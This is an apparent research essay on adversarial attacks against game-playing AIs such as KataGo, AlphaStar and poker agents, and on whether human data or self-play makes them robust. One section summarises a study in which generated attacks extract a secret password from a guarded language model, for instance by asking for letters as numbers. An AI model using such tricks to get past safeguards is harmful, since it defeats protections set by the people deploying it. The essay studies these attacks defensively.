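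Only endangered rings would reveal the difference, and they are rare in human games too. If they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, as Wu estimates, Ju and colleagues' million games included fewer than 1,000 useful examples. If the ring affects the choice of move on 20 turns of a 200-move game, at most one training position in 10,000 depends on judging a ring correctly. A network that got all of these wrong would lose no more than 0.01 percentage points of move-matching accuracy.

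Good players may make the shortage worse because they deal with the danger early, by adding a protective stone or connecting to a safe group. Most rings in their game records will therefore tend to survive, and a network could learn from this that rings are safe. When a large ring does die, its owner will often resign before the opponent removes the stones, so the record doesn't include the capture.

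Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues found a similar problem with ladders, which are common. They collected about 1.7 million ladders from the Tygem games, half of which ended in an escape. Then they froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal activity whether the chased stones would escape. If the network had learned how ladders work, this output should have been able to use that knowledge.

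On new ladders, the convolutional network's predictions were right 59.15% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. The mixed network got 80.01%. Almost anyone ranked 7 dan can read a ladder, but the convolutional network didn't learn to do it reliably after being trained on a million of their games. The test was somewhat harsh, since it counted uncertain answers as wrong, and ladders can run across the whole board, which is hard for a small convolutional network. Still, the result fits the idea that a network can copy the decisions of people who understand something without learning much of what they understand. Strong players seldom play out a ladder that they know will fail, so their games show the decision to avoid it but not the moves that explain why.

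### Other programs with human teachers

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 had learned partly from human games. At a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, China, David Silver said that both of its networks drew on hundreds of thousands of games by skilled players, according to Okun, who covered the event. Lee lost the first three games and seemed to be losing the fourth. Then, at move 78, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's in the centre, and AlphaGo answered badly.

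WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that AlphaGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then played very badly and resigned after move 180. The delay between the mistake and the collapse is much like the one KataGo shows in a cyclic attack. DeepMind called these lasting misjudgements "delusions", and knew before the match that AlphaGo had one in about every five games.

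This game is weaker evidence against human data than it looks. AlphaGo's value network was the part that failed, and the version DeepMind described in 2016 was trained on self-play positions, so human games influenced it only indirectly. Lee's move was also brilliant. Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not foreseen it, so human games could hardly have taught AlphaGo to expect it. The cyclic attack, by contrast, exploits a mistake that ordinary players wouldn't make.

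The fifth game may be a closer parallel. AlphaGo won, but it lost ground early in one corner, and the professional Michael Redmond suspected that it had missed a capturing technique called the tombstone squeeze. Go players learn this as a pattern, but someone who doesn't know it has to work out a long sequence of moves. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo missed something that skilled players recognise on sight, even though its training had started with such players' games.

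Silver's account of how DeepMind got rid of the delusions counts against the idea that human games are the remedy. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he describes 100 positions that AlphaGo had misjudged. AlphaZero, which used no human games, came to judge all 100 correctly without any special training on them. When the team started again from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. Silver attributes this to learning by trial and error, which he says lets a program find and fix gaps in its own knowledge.

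But the collection contained only errors DeepMind already knew about, and nobody was training an opponent to find new ones. A program can pass such a test and still have a weakness as serious as KataGo's.

Two Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, could be more informative, because people have used the cyclic attack against FineArt and a video of test positions shows both programs misjudging rings.

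Tencent's FineArt learned from expert human games and then from playing itself in its early training, according to China Daily (2017). Its team leader, Liu Yongsheng, also told Synced (2017) that it learned from databases of human games and from self-play. By March 2017, it had played more than 500 online games against people, including over 100 well-known players. Professionals studied its games for weaknesses and suggested corrections. Liu said that FineArt was much better than many other programs at capturing races, the kind of fight that a cyclic attack wins.

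If FineArt kept this training, a program with a lot of human help has the same weakness as KataGo. But both reports date from the spring of 2017, more than six months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. Tencent could have retrained FineArt without human games long before anyone tried the cyclic attack on it.

It is less clear whether Golaxy learned from human games. In *Chinese AI Go program wins faceoff with top player Ke Jie*, Gao quotes its chairman, Jin Xing, as saying that the program had learned from the AlphaGo research but used different features, network structure and algorithms. One of DeepMind's AlphaGo papers describes a program trained on human games and another describes a program trained without them, so Jin could have meant either approach. Golaxy isn't evidence for or against using human data until someone establishes how it learned.

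Chess engines before neural networks had a different kind of human prior. They judged positions by rules that people had written, and strong players developed "anti-computer" tactics against them. One method was to lock the pawns together so that nothing important could happen within the number of moves the engine searched, then prepare a slow attack. Garry Kasparov won this way in the third game of his 2003 match against X3D Fritz, which shuffled its pieces back and forth while he built up his position. Chess programmers knew that slow plans exist, but it is hard to turn that knowledge into a rule that works in every position. Kasparov was one of the best players in history, so his win doesn't show that a weak player could have done the same.

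### How imitators drift

Imitation also has a general weakness that has nothing to do with rings. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. An imitator, $\hat\pi$, copies a teacher, $\pi^*$, and makes a mistake in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the teacher would get into. If $J$ is the expected total cost, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

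$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because one mistake can lead to others. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in situations that the teacher would also have reached, so its training applies. On average, the chance of making that first mistake at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$. Afterwards, the imitator may be in situations the teacher never reached, and in the worst case it makes a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Summing over $T$ steps gives $T \times \varepsilon \times T$.

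For example, if an imitator that errs once in 1,000 situations could always recover straight away, its mistakes would add only about $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ to the total cost of a 100-step task. The bound allows for 10, a hundred times as much.

The formula describes a worst case and isn't much use for calculating anything in Go. Networks that imitate people miss the person's move nearly half the time, which makes the bound far larger than the greatest possible cost. Most of those misses are harmless, since the network has picked another reasonable move. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ does carry over to Go. It covers mistakes only in situations that arise when the teacher is playing.

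In a game, the opponent also helps decide which positions arise. Against an ordinary opponent, an imitator drifts away from its examples by accident, when it plays odd moves. The cyclic adversary deliberately steers the game toward positions where its victim's errors are largest. Even if a network matched people perfectly in every position from a million human games, that would not guarantee anything about how it would play in positions those games never reached.

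A well-known remedy, which Ross and Bagnell developed with Geoffrey Gordon, is to let the imitator act, ask the teacher what they would have done in each situation it reached, and train it on the answers. For Go, this would mean showing people the program's games against an adversary and asking them to correct its moves. Those corrections would also be human data, but of a kind that no archive of ordinary games contains. Amateurs see the trap at once when someone shows them the position, but this is evidence about the corrections they would make, not about recorded games, in which the position hardly ever comes up.

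### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained the same strong Go network with and without human games and then attacked both versions equally hard. The comparison would need more than two versions, because there are several ways to train on human games.

| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Self-play from random moves | The baseline |
| Human games first, then self-play | Whether a human starting point has a lasting effect |
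| Self-play with a constant penalty for straying from a model of human moves | Whether continuing human influence protects the program |
| Self-play from random moves, with as many added ring positions as the human games contain | Whether any benefit comes from human judgement or just from seeing rings |

The penalty in the third version is known as human regularisation. It matters because self-play programs learn mostly from their recent games, so after months of training they may retain little of what they first learned from human games.

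All four versions should have the same network design and the same total amount of computation, including the computation used to learn from human games. They should also be equally strong when the attack begins. Otherwise, one version might lose less often because it played better Go. The researchers could adjust each version's number of visits until all four scored equally well against a set of outside programs. More visits also make the cyclic attack harder, so the test would be worth repeating with equal visits.

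Each version would then need its own adversary, trained from scratch with the method Wang and colleagues used on KataGo. Reusing an old adversary would be misleading, because a program can look safe until an adversary trains against it, as the transformer did. The best result to report would be how much training computation an attacker needed to win half its games. If attacking the human-trained version took ten times as much, human games would have helped, even if that version lost in the end.

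The researchers would also have to look at how each adversary won, because a human-trained program might resist the cyclic attack but lose to one nobody has seen yet. In that case, training on human games would have replaced one weakness with another. The researchers would also need to train each version several times, since a difference between two single runs could be due to luck.

This would take a lot of computation but is probably feasible. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that started from scratch and reached about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics processors. The original cyclic adversary could win on boards as small as 12×12, so researchers could also save computation by using a 13×13 board.

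A much easier test is possible today with KataGo's Human SL network, which imitates players of a chosen rank. Anyone can download it, give it the 24 positions that Ju and colleagues used, and measure how much probability it assigns to the moves that save the ring. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Repeating it at different rank settings would be more informative. If the network learned the danger of rings from human games, the saving moves should become more probable as the setting goes from beginner to expert, and this increase should disappear when the researcher changes one stone to break the ring.

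## Can self-play be made robust without human data?

Nobody has tested whether training on human games would have protected KataGo. Most attempts to repair it have used adversarial training, in which a program trains on attacks that beat it. KataGo's developers wrote practice positions by hand, while Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries to find the attacks automatically. Their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, sets three goals for a repaired program: it shouldn't make losing mistakes that a person would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computation to beat it, and extra search should help it overcome any remaining weakness.

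Since hand-written positions are a human prior, the automatic method is a better test of whether self-play can become robust without people's help.

### Practising with rings

When KataGo starts a game from a position with a ring, it plays both sides as usual and learns from the result. According to a post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on a Go forum, the network first learns to judge positions in which the capture is almost complete. Later networks can then use those judgements to learn about earlier positions, where the ring can still escape. The post predicted that KataGo would still be quite exploitable early in this process.

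KataGo eventually stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary. But the adversary started winning again after researchers resumed training it against the repaired program. The table shows the results against three successive versions of KataGo.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
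| December 2023 | Tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Tuned cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift adversary needed 6% as much training computation as the December 2023 network. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from that attack and from the tuned cyclic attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network by building a larger, more elongated ring. The two figures come from different adversaries, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

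The new attacks closely resembled the old one. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network arranged the stones inside the ring in a distinctive pattern with two cuts. Despite these differences, a person defends against all the versions in much the same way.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, KataGo's developer, says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because capturing races vary in so many ways. If a race depended on just five features with four possible values each, there would be $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Wu says a person can often understand the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of many of the combinations.

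People can also copy the newer attacks. Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten earlier programs, needed more than 20 attempts to win with the two-cut version against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In his failed attempts, KataGo responded to the danger in time. He won with a move that threatened other stones connected to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. The threat was valuable enough that the move looked ordinary, and KataGo didn't use its last chances to save the ring.

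The bigger ring was easier for him, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. His gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit per move, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Adding positions to KataGo's training had therefore made the program harder to beat, but the program still made losing mistakes that a person could learn to exploit.

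### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues automated the contest between adversary and defender. They began with the 2022 KataGo network that had lost to the original cyclic attack. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new defender.

The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget how to play ordinary Go. Adversarial games made up only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's main training. The team used a far larger share because it was willing to lose some general strength for robustness.

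Using 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. It also still resisted earlier adversaries, because its training data included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponent's strategy was otherwise very weak.

The final adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the final defender, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, and each round changed details such as the ring's size and location or the stones inside it. Nine rounds of training had not taught the defender a general method for judging rings.

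A real attacker might not follow the path the defender had prepared for. The team therefore trained a separate adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It had no access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. It rediscovered the attack in a new form, building a long ring and leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Even without search of its own, it won 13%.

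This adversary did much worse against deeper search. By the end of its training it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. Another new adversary also failed against deep search. The defence had made the attack harder to extend from shallow to deep search, which is useful protection for anyone who can run the extra computation.

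The defense did not increase the computation needed for every attack. The new adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 days of computation on one V100 chip, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended program. The 4% result also can't be used to estimate how safe the defender is at 4,096 visits, because the final adversary from the nine rounds won far more often against much deeper search.

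Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that researchers could either find ways to produce many different attacks with less computation, or find a training method that lets the defender learn more from each attack and so need less variety.

Where an adversary starts its training seems to affect which weakness it finds. In the nine rounds, each adversary continued from the previous one, and they all kept attacking rings. The gift adversary started from the early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a weakness unrelated to rings. Starting there did not always lead to a new weakness, however, since the separate adversary did the same and still attacked rings.

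### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since those tests. According to its training site, the first official release that could run transformer networks came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. By November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer. The run has now produced more than 106 million training games.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on these transformer networks. They may be more robust than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat, because KataGo has trained on ring positions for years and its new networks had a far larger training run. But the earlier transformer also lost few games until an adversary trained against it. KataGo's published ratings can't show whether the new networks are more robust, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. The project includes a variety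 of networks to reduce the effect of non-transitivity, but none of them is trained to exploit its opponent as an adversary is.

Some players believe the best programs are still beatable. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could win by pretending to play very badly and making messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He seems to have been describing the known attack, but he didn't name a program version or cite a specific game, so his remarks are weak evidence about the new transformers.

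KataGo has also had more exposure to outside games than its original training method suggests. According to a later project description, reproduced in the software catalogue entry *KataGo* (Le Bottin Linux, 2021), limited experiments with external data began at the end of a training run in June 2020. They continued into the public run, which produced the networks that the adversaries attacked. The external data gave mild benefits against some opponents. It also helped KataGo analyse situations that occur in human games but not in self-play.

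This small amount of outside data did not prevent the cyclic attack, which is further evidence that a little exposure to games from elsewhere isn't enough. But we can infer almost nothing from this about the effect of a large collection of human games.

The project made more use of human games in a special network for 9×9 boards. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists professional and amateur games among its sources, along with hand-chosen openings and games where one side had much more computation. In some fast tests from varied openings, the network rated as much as 200 Elo points above KataGo's main networks. Since the developers combined several sources and trained only on small boards, we can't tell how much the human games contributed. They used all these sources to broaden the range of positions, which other opponents or generated positions could also do.

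Training for strength alone can work against robustness. According to KataGo's page of extra networks, one small network seems to have been optimised to beat superhuman opponents in direct matches, and it might be fragile in unfamiliar situations and play poor moves when it is behind.

### When self-play comes with a guarantee

The best example of robust play without human data comes from poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind many strong poker programs, is a form of self-play that keeps track of how much better each alternative action would have done. If $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $u_t(\sigma_t)$ is what the current strategy earned on average, the total regret for that action after $T$ rounds is

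$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(a) - u_t(\sigma_t)\right]$$

In the next round, the program chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. For example, suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1 point, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2 points. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

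In poker, the algorithm does this at every decision point and weights each result by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point. The current strategy may keep changing, so the program uses its average strategy over all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the exploitabilities of their average strategies sum to at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound falls towards zero as training continues.

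In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method to compute a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They also calculated a best response to it, meaning a counter-strategy that wins as much as possible on average, and it won less than a thousandth of a big blind per game. The program did not learn from human games, so robustness does not always require human data.

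But the guarantee applies only to the game that the algorithm solves. No-limit hold'em allows so many bet sizes that programs have often solved a simplified version and translated real bets into it. Slumbot used this approach, and earlier tests found that attackers could win large amounts from it. Libratus, which also used regret minimisation, beat four top professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017, which showed that it was strong but not that it was hard to exploit.

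Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles in 2017 for games too large to solve this way. The method keeps a population of strategies for each player and plays them against one another to fill in a table of payoffs. From this table, it calculates a mixture of the current strategies, often a Nash equilibrium of the small game they form. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a best response to the mixture, adds that response to the population, and repeats.

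In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with only rock. The best response is paper. If those are the only two options, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further response can gain anything. Self-play against only the latest version would have gone from scissors back to rock.

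This process must eventually find an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game if the best responses are exact, but it might have to add every possible strategy first. In Go, researchers can train only approximate best responses. Training the original cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, so training seven adversaries of that kind would take about as much as training KataGo again. An adversary might also miss an attack that exists, which would make the population seem safer than it is.

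DeepNash learned the board game Stratego by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. Players can't see which pieces their opponent has where, and Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times the size of Go's. Julien Perolat and colleagues presented DeepNash in 2022 and reported that it won 84% of its games against expert players on an online platform.

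DeepNash keeps self-play from cycling endlessly through strategies by penalising each player for straying from a reference strategy. With this penalty, learning settles at a fixed point, which becomes the new reference, and the process starts again. In theory, the repeated steps lead towards an equilibrium. The procedure resembles regularisation towards human play, but the reference comes from the program's own training.

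The theory concerns an idealised version of the method, and nobody can calculate DeepNash's exploitability in full Stratego. Still, Tseng and colleagues suggest that response oracles or DeepNash's approach might discover strategies like the cyclic attack during training and eliminate the weakness. No one seems to have tested this with a superhuman Go program.

In 2025, Max Rudolph and colleagues reported on thousands of training runs comparing these methods in hidden-information games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Methods based on fictitious play, response oracles and regret minimisation did not do better than generic policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely. A method with a better theoretical guarantee may therefore be no harder to exploit once it relies on neural networks and limited training.

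### Leagues of opponents

DeepMind used a more practical version of this idea for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. It trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen past ones. In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

The main agents were the ones meant to become strong. They played against one another and against past members of the league, with more games against opponents that they often lost to. If agent $A$ is choosing a past opponent $B$, the chance of picking $B$ is proportional to

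$$\left(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p$$

where a larger $p$ puts more emphasis on difficult opponents. Suppose $p$ is 2, and a main agent beats one past opponent 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. The weights are $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so it plays the second opponent 25 times as often.

The league also contained two kinds of exploiters. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, much as Wang's adversary trained to beat KataGo, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter could win with a trick that would fail against everyone else, and the main agents then had to learn to stop it. AlphaStar's training therefore included a search for such tricks, which KataGo's did not.

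Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the league's parts in smaller experiments on one map with one matchup. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Agents trained only against the latest agents were rated nearly as high as those trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but they were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions, another weakness that couldn't be seen from a high rating.

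AlphaStar used human data throughout training, so it doesn't show that leagues can do without it. All of its agents started by imitating human replays. During later training, the team penalised them for straying too far from the imitation network and gave them examples of human opening plans to follow. Exploiters also returned periodically to the imitation network before looking for a new weakness, so human games influenced the variety of attacks as well as the main agents' play.

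When the team removed human data in the smaller experiments, the agent became far weaker. One likely reason is that a StarCraft player makes thousands of decisions before winning or losing, and random play rarely produces a sensible plan. Human games give the agent a starting point to learn from. Go programs don't have this difficulty, since AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and became superhuman. The StarCraft result measures strength, so we can't tell from it whether an equally strong agent trained without human games would be easier to exploit.

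AlphaStar could also be tricked, even though it was trained with human data and a league. In a live match in January 2019, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat an earlier version by repeatedly flying a few units into its base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its main army back to defend, which gave him time to build a stronger force. This was a single game against an expert, and the agent predated the final league, so it is weak evidence of how often the trick would have worked later.

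Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested the value of varied opponents more directly in 2022. They trained victims against populations of different sizes in two simple games, then trained new adversaries to attack them. Victims trained against larger populations were more robust, in that attackers had to train longer before they could win. This is good evidence that variety can help without human examples, but the games were far smaller than Go.

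Fighting games are a harder test, because players must react quickly and choose among many combinations of moves. Ding's thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers FightLadder, a platform for such games that tests exploitability separately from ordinary performance. Ding and colleagues first presented the platform in 2024, with league training and response oracles among its methods. They reported that it was difficult to train a non-exploitable agent in the two-player games without human knowledge or demonstrations. Finding out whether demonstrations would solve the problem would require training comparable agents with them and attacking those agents too.

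An opponent may also be dangerous only in a particular situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a training method that chooses the opponent and the game setting together. Each repair to KataGo varied only one of these. Its developers started games from ring positions but had KataGo play against itself, and it might not have learned to attack the ring. Tseng and colleagues used a dangerous opponent but began from normal starting positions, so the defender had to play many moves to reach the situation it needed to practise. Combining an adversary with generated ring positions might teach the defender faster, although the training could still miss kinds of attack that neither included.

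### Asking a language model for new strategies

Human knowledge can also enter self-play as a source of ideas. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write strategies as computer programs, which competed against each other. They gave the model existing strategies and their scores, and it wrote a new one. Because it had learned from a large amount of human text and code, it could jump from one kind of strategy to another instead of making many small changes.

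Their most promising version keeps an archive of strategies for each side. If the language model classifies a new strategy as different from the most similar ones in the archive, the strategy is added. Otherwise, it replaces its closest match only if it performs better. The archive can keep an unusual strategy even if another kind wins more often. Ordinary self-play tends to lose this variety because it rewards only winning.

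The first test was a chase game in which the pursuer moves faster but turns slowly, while the evader can turn freely. The language model wrote 250 strategies for each side, including some that predicted the opponent's path and some that searched ahead. The best ones matched or beat strong human-designed strategies, but there was no clear statistical difference between the best methods. Even asking the model for new strategies without giving it earlier results worked well for the pursuer. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned good methods for this type of problem from textbooks and published code.

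In the second test, an attacker tried to make another language model reveal a secret password. Of the seven levels of defence, some checked incoming requests, others checked replies, and the last combined these checks. The table shows how often the best attacks typically succeeded at the harder levels, both for the archive method and for a version that received no feedback on its results.

| Defence level | With feedback and an archive | Without feedback |
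|---|---|---|
| 3: searches the reply for the password | 70% | 15% |
| 4: a language model checks the reply | 70% | 15% |
| 5: searches the request for suspicious words | 100% | 0% |
| 6: a language model checks the request | 90% | 0% |
| 7: combines all four checks | 0% | 0% |

The ideas for attacks came from prior knowledge, and competition showed which ones worked. In one successful attack, the attacker claimed to have misheard a nonsense word and asked the guarded model what it could have been. The model suggested the password. In another, the attacker requested the password as numbers that stood for letters. The first kind of trick got past checks on requests and the second got past checks on replies, but no attack did both well enough to beat level 7.

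The language model then wrote new defences, which also had to answer harmless questions correctly so that they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Within ten attempts, its defences blocked all 18 of the strong attacks chosen for the test. Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated self-play would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them. The Go results are a reason for caution. Each round of Tseng's training also closed the weakness it had just found, but new adversaries kept beating the retrained agents. The password test did not include new attackers trained against the finished defences.

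Every method in the study used a language model, so the study can't show that human knowledge is necessary for variety. In Go, adversaries found the passing trick, the cyclic attack and the gift attack without studying human games. A large enough collection of such opponents could probably replace human games as a source of attacks, though producing it would take a lot of computation. It is less clear that training against any number of opponents would teach current networks the general idea of a ring, which people can learn from a few examples. The networks that Ju and colleagues tested had not learned it from a million human games either.

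## Does being predictable make an agent easier to beat?

Most of the successful attacks on KataGo relied on foreseeing its replies. An agent trained without human data could still be both harder to predict and easier to exploit, because how predictable it is depends on who is predicting it.

In the cyclic attack that Pelrine annotated, KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 189 but played elsewhere. A person relying on experience of human games would have expected KataGo to save the ring, because almost any player would. The adversary could predict the mistake because its search queried KataGo's network to predict its replies. Pelrine played without this help, but he had studied games in which KataGo neglected its rings, and he planned his own games around that.

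The same KataGo move can surprise the person but not the attacker. In an invented example, the person gives the move a 5% chance and the attacker gives it 95%. Each forecast is scored with the penalty $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the move played. The person's penalty is 3.0 and the attacker's is 0.05.

Training on human games mainly affects how well people can predict an agent from their experience with human play. An attacker with a copy of the program can run it and see what it does, whether it learned from human games or self-play. But what the attacker learns may not apply to other programs. The adversary trained against KataGo often mispredicted other Go programs.

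Some agents make mistakes so often that an opponent can beat them without predicting their moves. One early KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that moved at random.

### When a player has to be unpredictable

In poker, a player whose actions give away their cards will lose money. Kuhn poker, a toy version with only a jack, a queen and a king, shows why. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the first player may bet another chip.

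Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the game's equilibrium strategies. In one of them, the first player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. Suppose the second player has the queen and faces a bet. The bet comes from a king three times out of four. Calling costs one chip and wins three if the bet was a bluff, so compared with folding it gains

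$$\tfrac14 \times 3 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = 0$$

The second player can do no better by calling than by folding. If the first player always bluffed with the jack, half of the bets would be bluffs and the second player would gain a chip per call on average. If the first player never bluffed, the second player would always fold the queen, and the first player would stop winning extra chips with the king.

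The first player could publish the one-third probability without losing anything, but must keep secret whether they will bluff with a jack in this particular hand. A strategy can therefore be safe even when the opponent knows it completely, as long as the opponent can't predict the outcome of each random choice.

Go and chess are different because both players see the whole board and take turns. If $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $v(s)$ is the value of position $s$ for the player about to move, then

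$$v(s) = \max_a\,\left[-v(s_a)\right]$$

A player who always chooses a move with the highest value is guaranteed at least $v(s)$, whatever the opponent does or knows, so this player never needs to randomise. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, someone who plays from a memorised table of correct moves will never lose, even to an opponent who has memorised the same table.

No Go program is flawless, so predictability can make it easier to beat. If a program makes 100 moves per game and makes a losing mistake in one of every 10,000 positions that ordinary opponents reach, it will make such a mistake in about 1% of its games. An opponent who knows one of those positions and can steer every game to it will win every time, even though the program itself is no weaker.

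Randomness gives a little protection. If a program always plays the same move in a given position, anyone who beats it once can replay the same game. Choosing at random among equally good moves would prevent this with almost no loss of strength. But the cyclic attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Pelrine aimed for a kind of position that the program misjudges, and he could adjust if it played different moves along the way.

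Random behaviour can also be a flaw in itself. A poker player who picks every action at random is hard to predict from one action to the next, but loses heavily to anyone who bets sensibly.

### Learning an opponent's habits

Strong poker programs usually treat each hand as if it were the first against that opponent. They aim for an equilibrium strategy, which is safe but wins less than it could from someone who folds too often. Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem to learn an opponent's habits during a session and exploit them.

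AlphaExploitem builds on AlphaHoldem, a poker agent that learned by playing against its strongest past versions. It adds a network that processes the record of earlier hands. One part of the network summarises each hand, and another processes the sequence of summaries. The added training opponents were older versions of AlphaExploitem and weak players written by hand. One of these weak players, the "maniac", raises almost all the time, and another, the "calling station", calls whatever happens.

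The hand-written players are a human prior because they are based on poker players' descriptions of common styles. This prior is about the opponent's flaws rather than how to play well.

The team tested the agent on two toy versions of poker, Kuhn and Leduc. They also tested it with the record of past hands hidden, to find out whether it was learning about its opponents. The table shows its average winnings in big blinds per hand.

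| Game | Weak opponents | With past hands | Past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc | New | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn | Used in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn | New | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc poker, access to a record of past hands roughly doubled the agent's winnings, even against weak players it had never faced. AlphaHoldem, which trained only against its own past versions, won about 0.5 from the Leduc opponents used to train the first agent. A program can therefore be hard to beat and still win much less than it could from weak opponents.

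The agent won most from aggressive players and very little from the cautious ones that poker players call "nits" or "rocks". Cautious players are easy to predict, but their mistakes are small, so predicting them correctly earns little.

All but one of the weak opponents followed fixed rules, and none of them learned. A person who noticed that AlphaExploitem was adapting could fold repeatedly to look timid, then change style once it started bluffing more. Murgoci and colleagues did not test this kind of deception. They found that the agent lost little to an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, but this doesn't show that it is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adjust to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against someone who chooses at random, but loses to anyone who notices the pattern.

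The new opponents were also variations on familiar styles, and both games are tiny. The team acknowledges that writing a useful set of weak players for full Texas hold'em may be harder.

### What Shin Jin-seo knew about KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows what a strong player can do after years of studying a program's games. Shin's two-stone handicap was worth about 18 points, according to Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed the following month in *go lives*. Shin also had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

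Shin lost the first game after KataGo played an unexpected opening move. According to Morse, Shin thought the move meant that the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best moves. He played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. In this game, misreading the program seems to have hurt Shin more than being predictable hurt KataGo.

In the second game, Shin drew KataGo into a large joseki, or standard corner sequence, and led the game along lines he had prepared, according to 일간스포츠's Korean press report *'신공지능' 신진서, AI 카타고에 반격…최종 3국서 승부 가린다* (2026). The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identifies the sequence as the Flying Dagger, which early versions of KataGo and Tseng's transformer also misplayed. According to that report, Shin wanted to leave KataGo as little open space as possible in which to catch up.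 He said afterwards that his opening plan had worked well.

Morse says Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo itself. He describes this sequence as the largest of the space-filling kind, and one of the few in which a player usually has to give the expected replies. KataGo's moves were therefore predictable largely because the alternatives were worse.

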